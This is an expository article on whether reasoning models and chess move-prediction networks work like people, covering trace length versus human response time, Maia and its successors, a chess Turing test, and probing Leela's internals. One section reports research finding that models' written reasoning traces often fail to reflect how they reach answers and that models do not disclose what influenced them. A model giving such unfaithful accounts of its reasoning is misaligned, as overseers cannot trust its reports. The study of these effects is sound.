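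The 0.97 figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven points. Someone who hadn't seen the data would probably guess that a short sum takes less work than a puzzle with coloured grids. The correlations within tasks are more informative, but they may partly reflect how long each problem takes to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of choosing between possible explanations, problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. After the researchers controlled for problem length, the link between trace length and human time remained clear for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

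Researchers can also deal with this by setting the difficulty in advance. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The posts were all of similar length. The choice was easy when only one post contained a severe slur. When both contained the same slur, people had to weigh other details and took 31 per cent longer, and the models' reasoning traces were 51 to 306 per cent longer.

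For individual decisions, the correlation between a person's time and the length of a model's trace was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 after Davidson averaged the decisions by the kinds of language in the two posts. Averaging removes noise, such as a participant's slow reading or distraction. The high figures show that people and models find the same kinds of case hard, but they can't be used to predict how long a person will take over a particular pair of posts.

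Critics accepted that such correlations exist but questioned what they mean. In one of several published replies to de Varda and colleagues, Dujmović compared a bird and a car, whose behaviour can be correlated although their mechanisms differ. For example, both take longer to travel further. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues answered that the match is a real regularity in how people and models allocate effort, whether or not they use the same algorithm.

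### Changing the effort setting

Some models have a setting for reasoning effort. Vankov and colleagues, another group of critics, changed it in GPT-OSS-120B and found little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also noted that the model wrote a long reasoning trace for 2 + 2. They suspected trace length was a stylistic pattern learned in training.

Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes the match with human times. They ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort on all the tasks except the visual puzzles. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 but hardly changed with the setting. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.89 at every setting.

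This is weak evidence that the match is robust, because the effort setting changed the traces too little to test the match well. In arithmetic, average length was almost the same at low and high effort. The statistical tests for a difference were also inconclusive. Hu and Wang infer that the setting acts as a ceiling on length, and that training determines how a model divides its tokens among problems.

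Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier and harder versions of sums, such as two numbers or three, with or without carrying. The harder version produced the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people reliably when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar difference. General wordiness would not produce that pattern. But adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two under almost any method, so most of these comparisons would come out the same way for a system that added differently from people. The carrying effect is more specific, though the models could have learned to carry from the many written examples of it.

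Training affects how closely a model's trace lengths match human times. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with models trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1's trace lengths had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times, while the imitators' averaged 0.34. The imitators wrote text that looked like reasoning, so writing in that style is evidently not enough to produce as close a match.

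The length of a reasoning trace is also a poor measure of work on unfamiliar problems. *Performative Thinking?* trained small networks on records of a standard search algorithm solving mazes, so the exact number of steps each maze required was known. The networks wrote far too much for some trivial mazes, and when the mazes differed from those in training, the length of their traces correlated only loosely with the number of steps.

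A third check is whether a model that solves two unrelated problems in a single request writes a trace about as long as the two separate traces combined. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports a test of ten models on 250 such pairs. Most of the models wrote more for harder problems, but all of them failed this check. It would be worth giving the pairs to people too, since solving one problem may leave them tired, or make them quicker, on the next.

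### Agreeing across problems, differing within them

Two systems can have the same order of problems from quickest to slowest and still behave in opposite ways on each problem. In this invented example, people and a model each attempt three problems ten times. Both solve the easy one eight times, the medium one six times and the hard one four times.

| Problem | People, right | People, wrong | People, average | Model, right | Model, wrong | Model, average |
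|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 22 s | 12 s | 20 s | 180 tokens | 280 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Medium | 48 s | 28 s | 40 s | 360 tokens | 460 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Hard | 78 s | 48 s | 60 s | 480 tokens | 680 tokens | 600 tokens |

On each problem, the model's average token count is exactly ten times people's average time in seconds, so the correlation between the two averages is 1. But on every problem, people spend less time on failed attempts than on successful ones, while the model writes more tokens when it fails.

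Wang found this pattern by reanalysing de Varda and colleagues' data. On the visual puzzles, the models' traces were somewhat longer for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about a quarter longer than their successful ones. Pooling attempts across puzzles would hide the difference in people's times, because people finish easy puzzles quickly and usually solve them, which almost cancels the extra time they spend on successful attempts at any given puzzle.

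Participants solved the visual puzzles by editing a grid, so Wang could see how they spent their time. The typical participant made 16 edits in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. Some people apparently gave up early, while others failed despite working hard. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

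The pattern was weaker on the other tasks. On the short stories, the models again wrote more when they were wrong, but the difference for people was too small to be reliable. On the ordering problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. A joint analysis of the problems they shared found a difference between people and models, but each model made only five to eight errors. The data also contain only one attempt per model at each problem, so Wang compared different models on the same problem rather than repeated attempts by one model.

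The pattern also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted solutions to a set of mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek-R1 did best on traces of below-average length, where it was right 93 per cent of the time, but it was right only 44 per cent of the time in the longest tenth. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was still right 84 per cent of the time in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. The longest traces may belong to the hardest problems, so these figures don't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of difficulty.

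If the difference on the visual puzzles is real, it may come from the decision to stop rather than the steps before it. A volunteer saves time by giving up on a puzzle, but a model has no comparable reason to stop unless its training gave it one. Wang suggests giving the same model different token limits on the same problem and measuring whether the extra tokens make a right answer more likely. With human volunteers, researchers could raise the reward for solving a puzzle. If failed attempts then became as long as successful ones, the original difference would mostly reflect motivation.

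In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) similarly separated two stages of a task, in which participants first choose what evidence to collect and then draw a conclusion from it. Reasoning made the models' conclusions much more like people's but did far less to make their evidence collection humanlike, a difference that a single similarity score would have hidden.

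### What people and models write

The length of a person's or model's reasoning doesn't show what the reasoning contains. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including breaking a problem into parts, checking a result, working backwards from the goal, and judging whether one knows enough to solve the problem. They looked for these elements in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and in 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from people working on 30 problems that the models also attempted.

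Nearly every element appeared in the models' traces, but people and models differed in how often and when they used them. On loosely defined problems, such as dilemmas, both groups used fewer elements, and the models monitored their own reasoning less than people did. The models most often started to build a solution before they had worked out what the problem involved. In successful attempts, both people and models more often began by identifying the important features and constraints.

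When people went wrong, their transcripts became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' traces stayed highly coherent even when they were wrong, which makes their errors harder to detect from the text.

The Decoder, describing an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a checkerboard problem that a person solved with a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens on it, listing coordinates one by one and moving back and forth between hypotheses. Similarly, a chess master sees that a pawn can't be stopped while a beginner counts every move, though both methods are human.

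Li and colleagues also told models to follow the order of steps found in successful traces. On loosely defined problems, this raised the accuracy of the strongest models by 9.7 percentage points, while weaker models did worse. The strongest models could evidently use a better order of steps but did not do so without being told.

A basic weakness of comparing transcripts is that people leave out whatever is automatic and whatever they have no time to say, while a model can write as much as its limit allows. If an element of reasoning is rare in the human transcripts, people may have used it without mentioning it. Counting elements in both sets of transcripts therefore compares how people and models put their reasoning into words, as well as how they reason.

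### Whether traces show how a model reached its answer

A more serious problem is that the words in a trace may have little to do with the computation that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several findings that suggest this. Researchers at New York University found that a string of meaningless dots could work in place of a written chain of reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in the traces of leading open models had hardly any effect on the answers.

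Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects related criticisms by Apple researchers as the result of a quirk in models that are now obsolete. Outsiders can't easily check whether newer models' traces are more faithful, because the leading American companies don't publish the raw traces.

Models sometimes go on writing after they have settled on an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports an experiment with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a given concept in a network's internal activity. The probes could sometimes identify the final answer long before the written reasoning reached it, mostly on easier questions. Stopping the model at that point saved up to 68 per cent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The length of the written reasoning therefore overstates how much work those answers took, though more of the text seems to contribute on harder questions.

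In other cases a trace does affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers depended on what was in their traces, but the models did not report this influence.

People make the same kind of mistake about themselves. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned the position. The chess players in the Einstellung experiment were also mistaken about their own search.

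Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that thinking aloud during a task is more reliable than giving reasons afterwards, as the shoppers did, because giving reasons afterwards requires people to guess at causes. Their case for trusting people who think aloud is based on a theory of human memory, in which speech draws on the same short-term store that the person is using to solve the problem. Nobody has an equivalent theory for language models, so the same case can't be made for a model's trace, even though it also comes before the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta that he doubts reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, gives them any incentive to write faithful traces.

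A chess player who stays silent will still find a move, usually the same one, but a reasoning model uses its own trace as input, so the text is part of the process even when it describes that process badly. This is why a string of dots can help, since it gives the network more steps in which to compute. Researchers can also test a trace in a way that de Groot could not test his players' reports, by deleting or changing a line, running the model again, and seeing whether the answer changes.

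### What shared difficulty can show

Finding that people and a model struggle with the same problems rules out some ways of solving them. A lookup table without stored delays, for example, would take equally long on every problem. A model whose difficulties depended mainly on punctuation or layout would not match people either. But shared difficulty can't identify the procedure when several procedures would produce the same order of difficulty, as is the case for most of the problems in these studies.

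Thinking in words sometimes makes people worse at a task, such as recognising a face they have just described. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested language models on six tasks of this kind. Reasoning greatly reduced the models' accuracy on three of them, but not on the other three. People and models may both spend longer on hard problems simply because it is sensible, but a shared handicap is harder to explain that way. The mixed result also fits the differences between people and models, since a model can keep track of a long list of details that a person would forget.

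Search and pattern recognition predict different orders of difficulty for some chess positions. An engine that deepens its search step by step finds a mate in three before a mate in five. The experts in the Einstellung experiment found only the mate in five, a more familiar smothered mate. If the two mates appeared on separate boards, a reasoning model that worked like a search engine should write more for the mate in five, while one that relied on familiar patterns should write more for the mate in three.

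Reflecting the smothered mate from left to right would further separate masters from a search engine. The solution stays the same length, so the engine should need about as long as before. Masters should take longer if recognising the pattern depends on its usual squares as much as their recall does. A language model that had learned the pattern mainly from written games might also take longer, or it might fail to recognise the reflected mate, because every square in the text would have a different name.

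## Models that predict human moves

Few chess players have taken part in think-aloud studies, but websites have recorded the moves of more than a billion games. Researchers use these records to build models that predict the move a person will play in a given position. The usual score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the human played. This measures output match, and whether it is also evidence of process similarity depends on how the model achieves it.

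### Regan's model

The simplest approach starts from an engine's evaluations and estimates how far people of a given strength fall short of them. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used this approach to measure players' skill by the quality of their moves instead of their results. It used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the legal moves in each position, and a formula with two adjustable numbers to turn those values into the probability that a player would choose each move.

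The formula starts with δᵢ, the difference in value between the best move and move i, which it scales down when one side is far ahead. It then computes

yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ / s)^c) and pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of move i. The best move's probability, p₀, takes whatever value makes all the probabilities add up to one. Regan and Haworth call s sensitivity, and it is lower for players who notice small differences between moves. They call c consistency, and it is higher for players who make fewer large mistakes. They fitted both numbers to tournament games between players of equal strength, at levels from 1600 to 2700.

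*Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (Regan, 2017) gives an example in which White can recapture a pawn in three ways. Taking with a pawn is best, a knight is 0.42 pawns worse, and a bishop is 0.55 pawns worse. With settings for players rated about 2050, y is 0.28 for the knight capture and 0.24 for the bishop capture. The pawn capture gets a probability of 0.576, so the knight capture gets 0.576^(1/0.28), or about 0.14, and the bishop capture gets about 0.10. The other legal moves share the remaining probability.

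In 155 recorded games with this position, 151 players took with the pawn, four with the knight and none with the bishop. Experienced players would reject the bishop capture because it lets Black exchange a knight for that bishop. The model cannot account for this because its only input is the list of engine values.

A more general limitation is that the model always ranks moves in the engine's order. Changing s and c alters the predicted frequency of mistakes, but the engine's best move remains the most likely one at every skill level, so the model can't predict that most players will make a particular mistake. In one set of 26,450 positions from games between players rated about 2050, players chose the engine's best move 47 per cent of the time. The model is still useful for detecting cheating, since it estimates how often an honest player of a given rating should play the same move as an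 engine.

Regan tried to fix this with an extended model that favours moves which look good early in the engine's search but turn out badly later. It matched the overall frequencies much more closely but gave almost no chance to some moves that people often play. In one opening position found in 911 games, 94 players moved a rook to d8, and the extended model gave that move a probability of one in 100 million. Regan compares this to timing 200 runners with a box of stopped watches. If the watches had stopped at a suitable range of times, their readings would match the overall distribution of the runners' times, but no reading would depend on the runner being timed.

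### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, wanted to predict individual human moves at each skill level. They first checked whether a weakened engine plays like a weaker person. They limited Stockfish to 15 search depths and compared its choices with human moves in Lichess games. The deeper versions generally predicted moves better at almost every skill level, including weak ones. Leela matched more human moves than Stockfish, but each version of Leela matched players of different strengths about equally well.

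McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by training a network with Leela's design on human games. The network receives the current position and the ones just before it, and gives each move a probability. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log p(m), where p(m) is the probability it gave to the move m that the person played. Maia predicts moves without search. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games.

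The researchers tested every version of Maia on 10,000 games from each rating band. They left out the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Each version predicted best near the level it had been trained on. Koerts (2024), in *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess*, puts their peak accuracies at 51 to 53 per cent, compared with at most 43 per cent for Leela and 41 per cent for Stockfish. The engines' scores indicate how much agreement with human moves a system can reach just by trying to play well.

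### Maia-2

Maia's nine versions learned separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent across ratings. For example, they may predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 will find the right move but one rated 1400 will blunder. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that has a learned list of numbers for each rating band. Both players' ratings influence the network's attention, so it can weigh the same position's features differently for a beginner and a master. Unlike Maia, it receives only the current position, not earlier ones.

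To check whether Maia-2's predictions were more coherent than Maia's, Tang and colleagues counted the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating. It did so in 27 per cent of positions for Maia-2 and 1 per cent for Maia. They also used probes to examine which of the network's internal representations of chess concepts vary with the rating setting.

On the Maia-2 paper's test set, Maia-2 correctly predicted an average of 53.3 per cent of human moves, compared with 51.4 per cent for the best version of Maia, 44.5 for the best version of Leela and 40.4 for the best version of Stockfish. Maia-2's lead over Leela was about 11 percentage points for the weakest group of players but only about five for the strongest. Strong players choose the engine's move more often, so training on human games improves predictions of their moves less.

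### Allie and Maia-3

Allie predicts the next move in a chess game from all the earlier moves, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Carlson (2026) explains in *Matilda* that Allie learns from human games to predict the move, the time the player spent on it, and the result of the game.

Allie can also search. At each position s in its search, it follows the move a with the highest value of

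Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the average value of the positions that the search has found after that move, P is the probability that the network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried a knight move 12 times and a rook move three times. The knight move has a probability of 0.6 and an average value of 0.50, and the rook move has a probability of 0.3 and an average value of 0.55. The formula gives about 0.68 for the knight move and 0.84 for the rook move, so the search tries the rook move next.

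The number of tries is proportional to the time Allie predicts a person will spend on the position. Allie therefore searches more in positions where people would stop to think, and it mainly explores moves people would consider.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) went back to predicting moves without search. Their model, Maia-3, uses the Chessformer design and takes the current position and the seven before it as input. They trained it on Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, and sampled the games so that every skill level counted equally.

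Like Allie, Maia-3 represents a rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 (the weak list) and one for a rating of 5000 (the strong list). For a rating k, the weight of the weak list is (5000 − k)/5000, so the mixture for a player rated 1500 is 70 per cent the weak list and 30 per cent the strong list. The model receives one mixture for each player.

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. The set leaves out the first ten moves of each game and everything after a player's clock falls below 30 seconds. For Maia, they used the version closest to the player's rating.

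| Model | Parameters | Search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million | no | 51.6 |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | no | 53.7 |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7 |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9 |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | no | 55.4 |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | no | 57.1 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-2, which learned from slower games than those in the test and does not receive the earlier positions in a game. When Monroe and colleagues varied the number of earlier positions their model received, its accuracy increased substantially as that number rose from zero to seven, but not beyond seven.

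Earlier positions hardly ever affect which move is best, so an ideal player could ignore them. But a person who has just moved two pieces towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack, even if a better move has appeared elsewhere. Earlier moves may also show how well someone is playing that day. Regan and Haworth's model leaves out both effects because it treats each choice as independent of the one before.

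GPT-3.5 shows why move-prediction accuracy should be interpreted cautiously. This general language model predicted human moves better than Maia or Maia-2, yet in Pleiss and colleagues' test, most of its moves were illegal even in common positions. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, since OpenAI released several under that name. Still, a model can evidently learn a good deal about which moves tend to follow which without reliably tracking the board.

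### The ceiling on accuracy

No model can match every human move, because people don't all choose the same one. Suppose that in some position, players with a given rating choose move A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. A model that always plays A matches 60 per cent of their choices, and no model with the same information can do better. A model that samples moves in the same proportions as people imitates them more faithfully but matches only 46 per cent of their choices on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46).

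In Regan's position with 911 games, players chose the same pawn move in 683 of them, or 75 per cent. A model that always predicted this move would match 75 per cent of the choices, and one that picked moves at random in the same proportions as the players would match about 58 per cent. But this is a well-known opening position, and many players were probably repeating moves they had studied. As Regan points out, the positions that occur often enough for such a count are the ones that players know from past games.

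This makes the ceiling hard to measure for middle-game positions, most of which occur only once. Without knowing the ceiling, we can't tell how close Maia-3's 57.1 per cent is to the best possible score. The ceiling also depends on the information a model receives. If the people who choose A always do so, a model that had seen their past games could predict their moves better than one that had only their ratings.

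Perplexity measures the probabilities a model gives to all the moves people play, instead of only its top choice. It is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(mₜ)),

where p(mₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the move a person played in position t, and n is the number of positions. Lower is better. In the example with A, B and C, a model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a perplexity of about 2.5, as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely moves. A model with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a perplexity of about 6.4. Both models match 60 per cent of the moves, but the second is far too confident.

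Maia-2 reduced average perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07, or about 13 per cent, while its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. Much of the progress was therefore in estimating how likely people were to play each move, which accuracy largely does not measure.

### Models of individual players

Some of the variation among players with the same rating comes from lasting differences in style. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that earlier researchers needed about 5,000 of a player's games to adapt Maia to that player. Playing that many takes roughly 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have done it. With only 1,000 games, the adapted model did worse than the unadapted Maia.

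Maia4All needs 20 games from a new player. The method first trains Maia-2 further on "prototype" players, who have long records, and gives each a separate list of numbers. For a new player, another network finds the most similar prototype. The new player's list starts as a copy of that prototype's, and training then adjusts it to fit the 20 games. This raised move-prediction accuracy from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent.

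Style seems to matter more among weaker players. When Carlson gave a model a separate list of numbers for each player, the average of −log p(m) fell by 0.28 per cent for players rated 2250 to 2500 and by 1.39 per cent for those rated 1000 to 1250. A likely reason is that strong players agree more often on which moves are worth considering.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of style. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and compared the overall distribution of each model's moves with that of the player's moves. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

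JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M),

where P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and D(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)). The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. In the example with A, B and C, the model that always plays A has a divergence of about 0.24 from the human players, while the one that samples as they do has a divergence of 0.

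Adding a short search to the models of the 16 players cut their average accuracy in predicting moves from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent. But it also made the models more like the players as measured by divergence, which fell from 0.141 to 0.101. For comparison, the divergence between two sets of games by the same player was 0.046.

The divergence is weak evidence here because Sogliuzzo and colleagues pooled the moves from all positions. They compressed each move into a point on a two-dimensional map and counted the points in each cell of a 15-by-15 grid. A model could get the right number of moves in each cell while making them in the wrong positions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that search may have brought the distributions closer just by smoothing them. A more convincing test would be to have a hundred players of similar strength choose a move in each of a few hundred unfamiliar positions,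 then compare the human and model distributions for each position. The same data would also show the highest accuracy a model could reach when predicting human moves.

### A Turing test in chess

People can also judge whether a model's play seems human. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) asked 24 chess players, with an average Lichess blitz rating of about 1560, to judge whether their opponent was a person or an engine. Each played eight games with five minutes on the clock, two against each of four opponents: a human rated about 1140, the version of Maia trained on players rated around 1100, a weakened Stockfish, and Stockfish at full strength.

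The games began from level positions after nine moves, so that memorised openings would not reveal which opponents were engines. For the same reason, an experimenter entered every opponent's moves after about ten seconds. The participants thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze and pupil size. After each game, they said whether the opponent was a human or an engine and rated its moves from 1 (like a computer's) to 7 (like a human's).

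The table combines figures from the published study and from Koerts's thesis on the same experiment. The last column gives the average increase in the participants' pupil diameter after the opponent moved.

| Opponent | Participants' points in 48 games | Games in which they judged it human | Humanness rating | Average fixation (ms) | Pupil increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 36 | 34 | 5.2 | 277 | 11.6 |
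| Maia | 32.5 | 33 | 5.0 | 275 | 13.0 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 13.5 | 18 | 3.6 | 272 | 12.5 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 1 | 12 | 3.2 | 272 | 11.4 |

Participants took Maia for a human almost as often as they did the actual human, and the difference in humanness ratings was not statistically significant. Both Stockfish versions scored clearly lower. But with only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between Maia and the human.

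Playing strength is a more serious problem. The participants usually beat the human and Maia and lost to both versions of Stockfish, so they may have concluded that strong opponents were engines. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using opponents of equal strength in future.

The participants' comments suggest that style mattered too. They used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often about the weakened Stockfish than about any other opponent. If they had been reacting only to strength, the full-strength version should have surprised them most. Weakened Stockfish mixes excellent moves with an occasional deliberately bad one that doesn't resemble a human mistake. Stronger participants tended to take Maia for a human more often, but this correlation was not statistically significant.

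Participants' fixation lengths and changes in pupil size did not differ reliably between opponents. The eye tracker recorded only the participants, so this result does not show that Maia and the human chose their moves in similar ways. The gaze test was also limited because participants had no head support, which made the recordings less accurate, and Koerts analysed how long they looked but not where.

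The test also leaves out thinking time. Maia spends the same amount of time on every position, which might have revealed that it was a machine if the experimenter had not imposed the ten-second delay. A model's moves can therefore pass as human even if the model fails on another process measure, such as thinking time.

### Predicting moves without search

Maia-3 predicts human moves better than any other model in the comparison, although it uses no search. De Groot's players did look ahead, often by several moves, so a model evidently can predict moves accurately without going through the same visible steps. Maia-3 may have learned in which positions people play a certain move without working out the line of play behind it. Its layers might also do some look-ahead.

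The best players are an exception. Carlson's Matilda takes the 16 moves that a mid-sized version of Maia-3 considers most likely, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns to adjust the moves' probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000 on Lichess, this raised prediction accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent.

To find out how much of the improvement came from search, Carlson trained two smaller versions that differed only in whether they received the engine's evaluations. The evaluations reduced the average of −log p(m) by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. The version without evaluations was about half a per cent better than Maia-3. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's top choice was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

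Carlson interprets this as the effect of human calculation. That is plausible, but the evaluations show only which moves fail. Stockfish's evaluation would help predict a grandmaster's choice just as much whether the grandmaster saw at a glance that a move loses a piece or needed a long calculation to find out.

Cheating could also produce this result, since Stockfish is good at predicting the moves of players who secretly use it. Carlson excluded engine accounts and those that Lichess had flagged, which together made up most of the data above a rating of 3000, but some cheaters may remain. A similar experiment with Go helps to rule this out. Search improved predictions by 1.8 per cent for moves that professionals played in 2014 and 2015, before Go programs could beat them, and made almost no difference for amateurs.

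These results don't show whether search would help predict the moves of ordinary chess players. Matilda had no engine evaluations for blitz games below 2800, so its small gains there aren't evidence either way. Allie's search improved its predictions by only 0.2 percentage points over a wide range of ratings. But that search evaluates positions with a network trained on human games, which may miss the same tactics when evaluating positions as when first choosing a move.

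### Imitation and its limits

A more basic objection is that these models match people because their training rewards them for doing so. Maia's designers adjusted its network until it reproduced human moves, which a network with enough data could do by any process that gives the right outputs. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, faces the same objection. CHREST's designers instead gave it human limits on memory and attention, then checked whether human-like recall followed.

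Defenders of these models can reply that a model that has only learned which moves are common should predict poorly how choices change with skill, which mistakes people make, and what people do in positions unlike any in its training data. Researchers have tested some of these abilities much more thoroughly than others.

Skill is the best-tested variable. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on, and Maia-2 often predicts that moves improve steadily as ratings rise. But the models learned from games labelled with the players' ratings, so they had examples from each level to imitate. The evidence would be stronger if a model trained only on players below 1800 correctly predicted how players rated 2200 differ from them. Carlson found that Maia-3 doesn't use ratings reliably above about 2600, which is discouraging on this point.

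There is less evidence on how well these models predict mistakes. Overall accuracy includes many easy recaptures and forced replies, which almost any competent model would predict. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict when a player would blunder, and it beat simpler methods. But predicting that someone will blunder is easier than predicting which wrong move they will choose. A harder test would measure accuracy on positions where the player made a serious mistake, particularly if the model had to identify mistakes that were common at one skill level and rare at another.

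The models have been tested least on unfamiliar kinds of positions. Most positions in the common test set are exact boards the model has never seen, because games soon diverge after the opening. Carlson also removed repeated positions from one evaluation and found that Matilda's advantage hardly changed. But all these positions come from ordinary games and contain the same pawn structures and castled kings as the training data.

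Chess960, with its shuffled starting positions, would be a better test, and Lichess already has records of people playing it. Maia-3 would probably be less accurate on these games, but people's moves in them might also be harder to predict. A copy of the model trained on Chess960 games would show how predictable those moves are. If ordinary Maia-3 were nearly as accurate as that copy, it must have learned something about how people choose moves that does not depend on familiar positions.

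Positions reflected from left to right would allow a more specific test. Masters recall fewer pieces from reflected boards, and they may also find fewer good moves on them. Researchers could give players of known rating either a normal position or its reflection, and use Maia-3 to predict the moves they choose in each. If Maia-3 depends on familiar squares as people do, it should predict which good moves players miss only in the reflection and which mistakes they make instead. Its accuracy might fall on reflected positions in ways that people's does not if it has merely learned typical positions.

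## Looking inside chess networks

Researchers have to examine the internal activity of a chess network such as Maia-3 to find out whether it looks ahead without search. They can use probes, which rely on recordings of that activity, or interventions, which change it.

### Probes and interventions on one position

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. The queen takes a pawn on h7, next to Black's king, with the support of a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. Leela's policy network gave the mate a probability of only 28.8 per cent. It gave 35.8 per cent to capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1 per cent to a different capture by the queen.

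Suppose we want to know whether a layer contains information about the rook's defence of h7. A probe takes the numbers z₁, z₂, … that the layer produces and computes

σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b),

where σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers run the network on thousands of positions and label each one according to whether a rook defends h7. They then adjust the weights w and the constant b until the result is close to 1 for positions with the defence and close to 0 for the others. If the probe also classifies new positions correctly, the layer contains the information in a simple form.

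A network may not use a concept even if a probe can read it from the network's internal values. For example, a tiny network might have two internal numbers, z₁ and z₂, where z₁ is 1 whenever a rook defends h7 but the move depends only on z₂. A probe could read the defence perfectly from z₁, yet changing z₁ would never change the move. A probe may also respond to something that only tends to accompany the concept. Researchers keep probes simple because the board determines whether a rook defends h7, so a complex enough probe could compute the answer without relying on the network's own processing.

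Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing its internal activity. Lin and colleagues broke this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and looked for ones they could interpret. One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. In this position it was correctly active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activity from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability the network gave to the mate fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent, although the board had not changed.

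Results can depend heavily on the strength of the intervention. Three other features carry information about the bishop from square d3 to square h7. Blocking that flow lowered the probability of the mate only to 23.4 per cent, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Subtracting twice the features' normal contribution lowered the probability to 0.7 per cent, but this result is harder to interpret because the subtraction may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

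Lin and colleagues also examined why the network did not choose the mate. When they switched off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, in front of White's king, the network's probability of choosing the mate rose to 90.6 per cent. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. This could be an alien heuristic, since checkmate ends the game and White's defence should not matter. But people worried about their own king also miss mates, and the result comes from a single position.

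### Human concepts in AlphaZero

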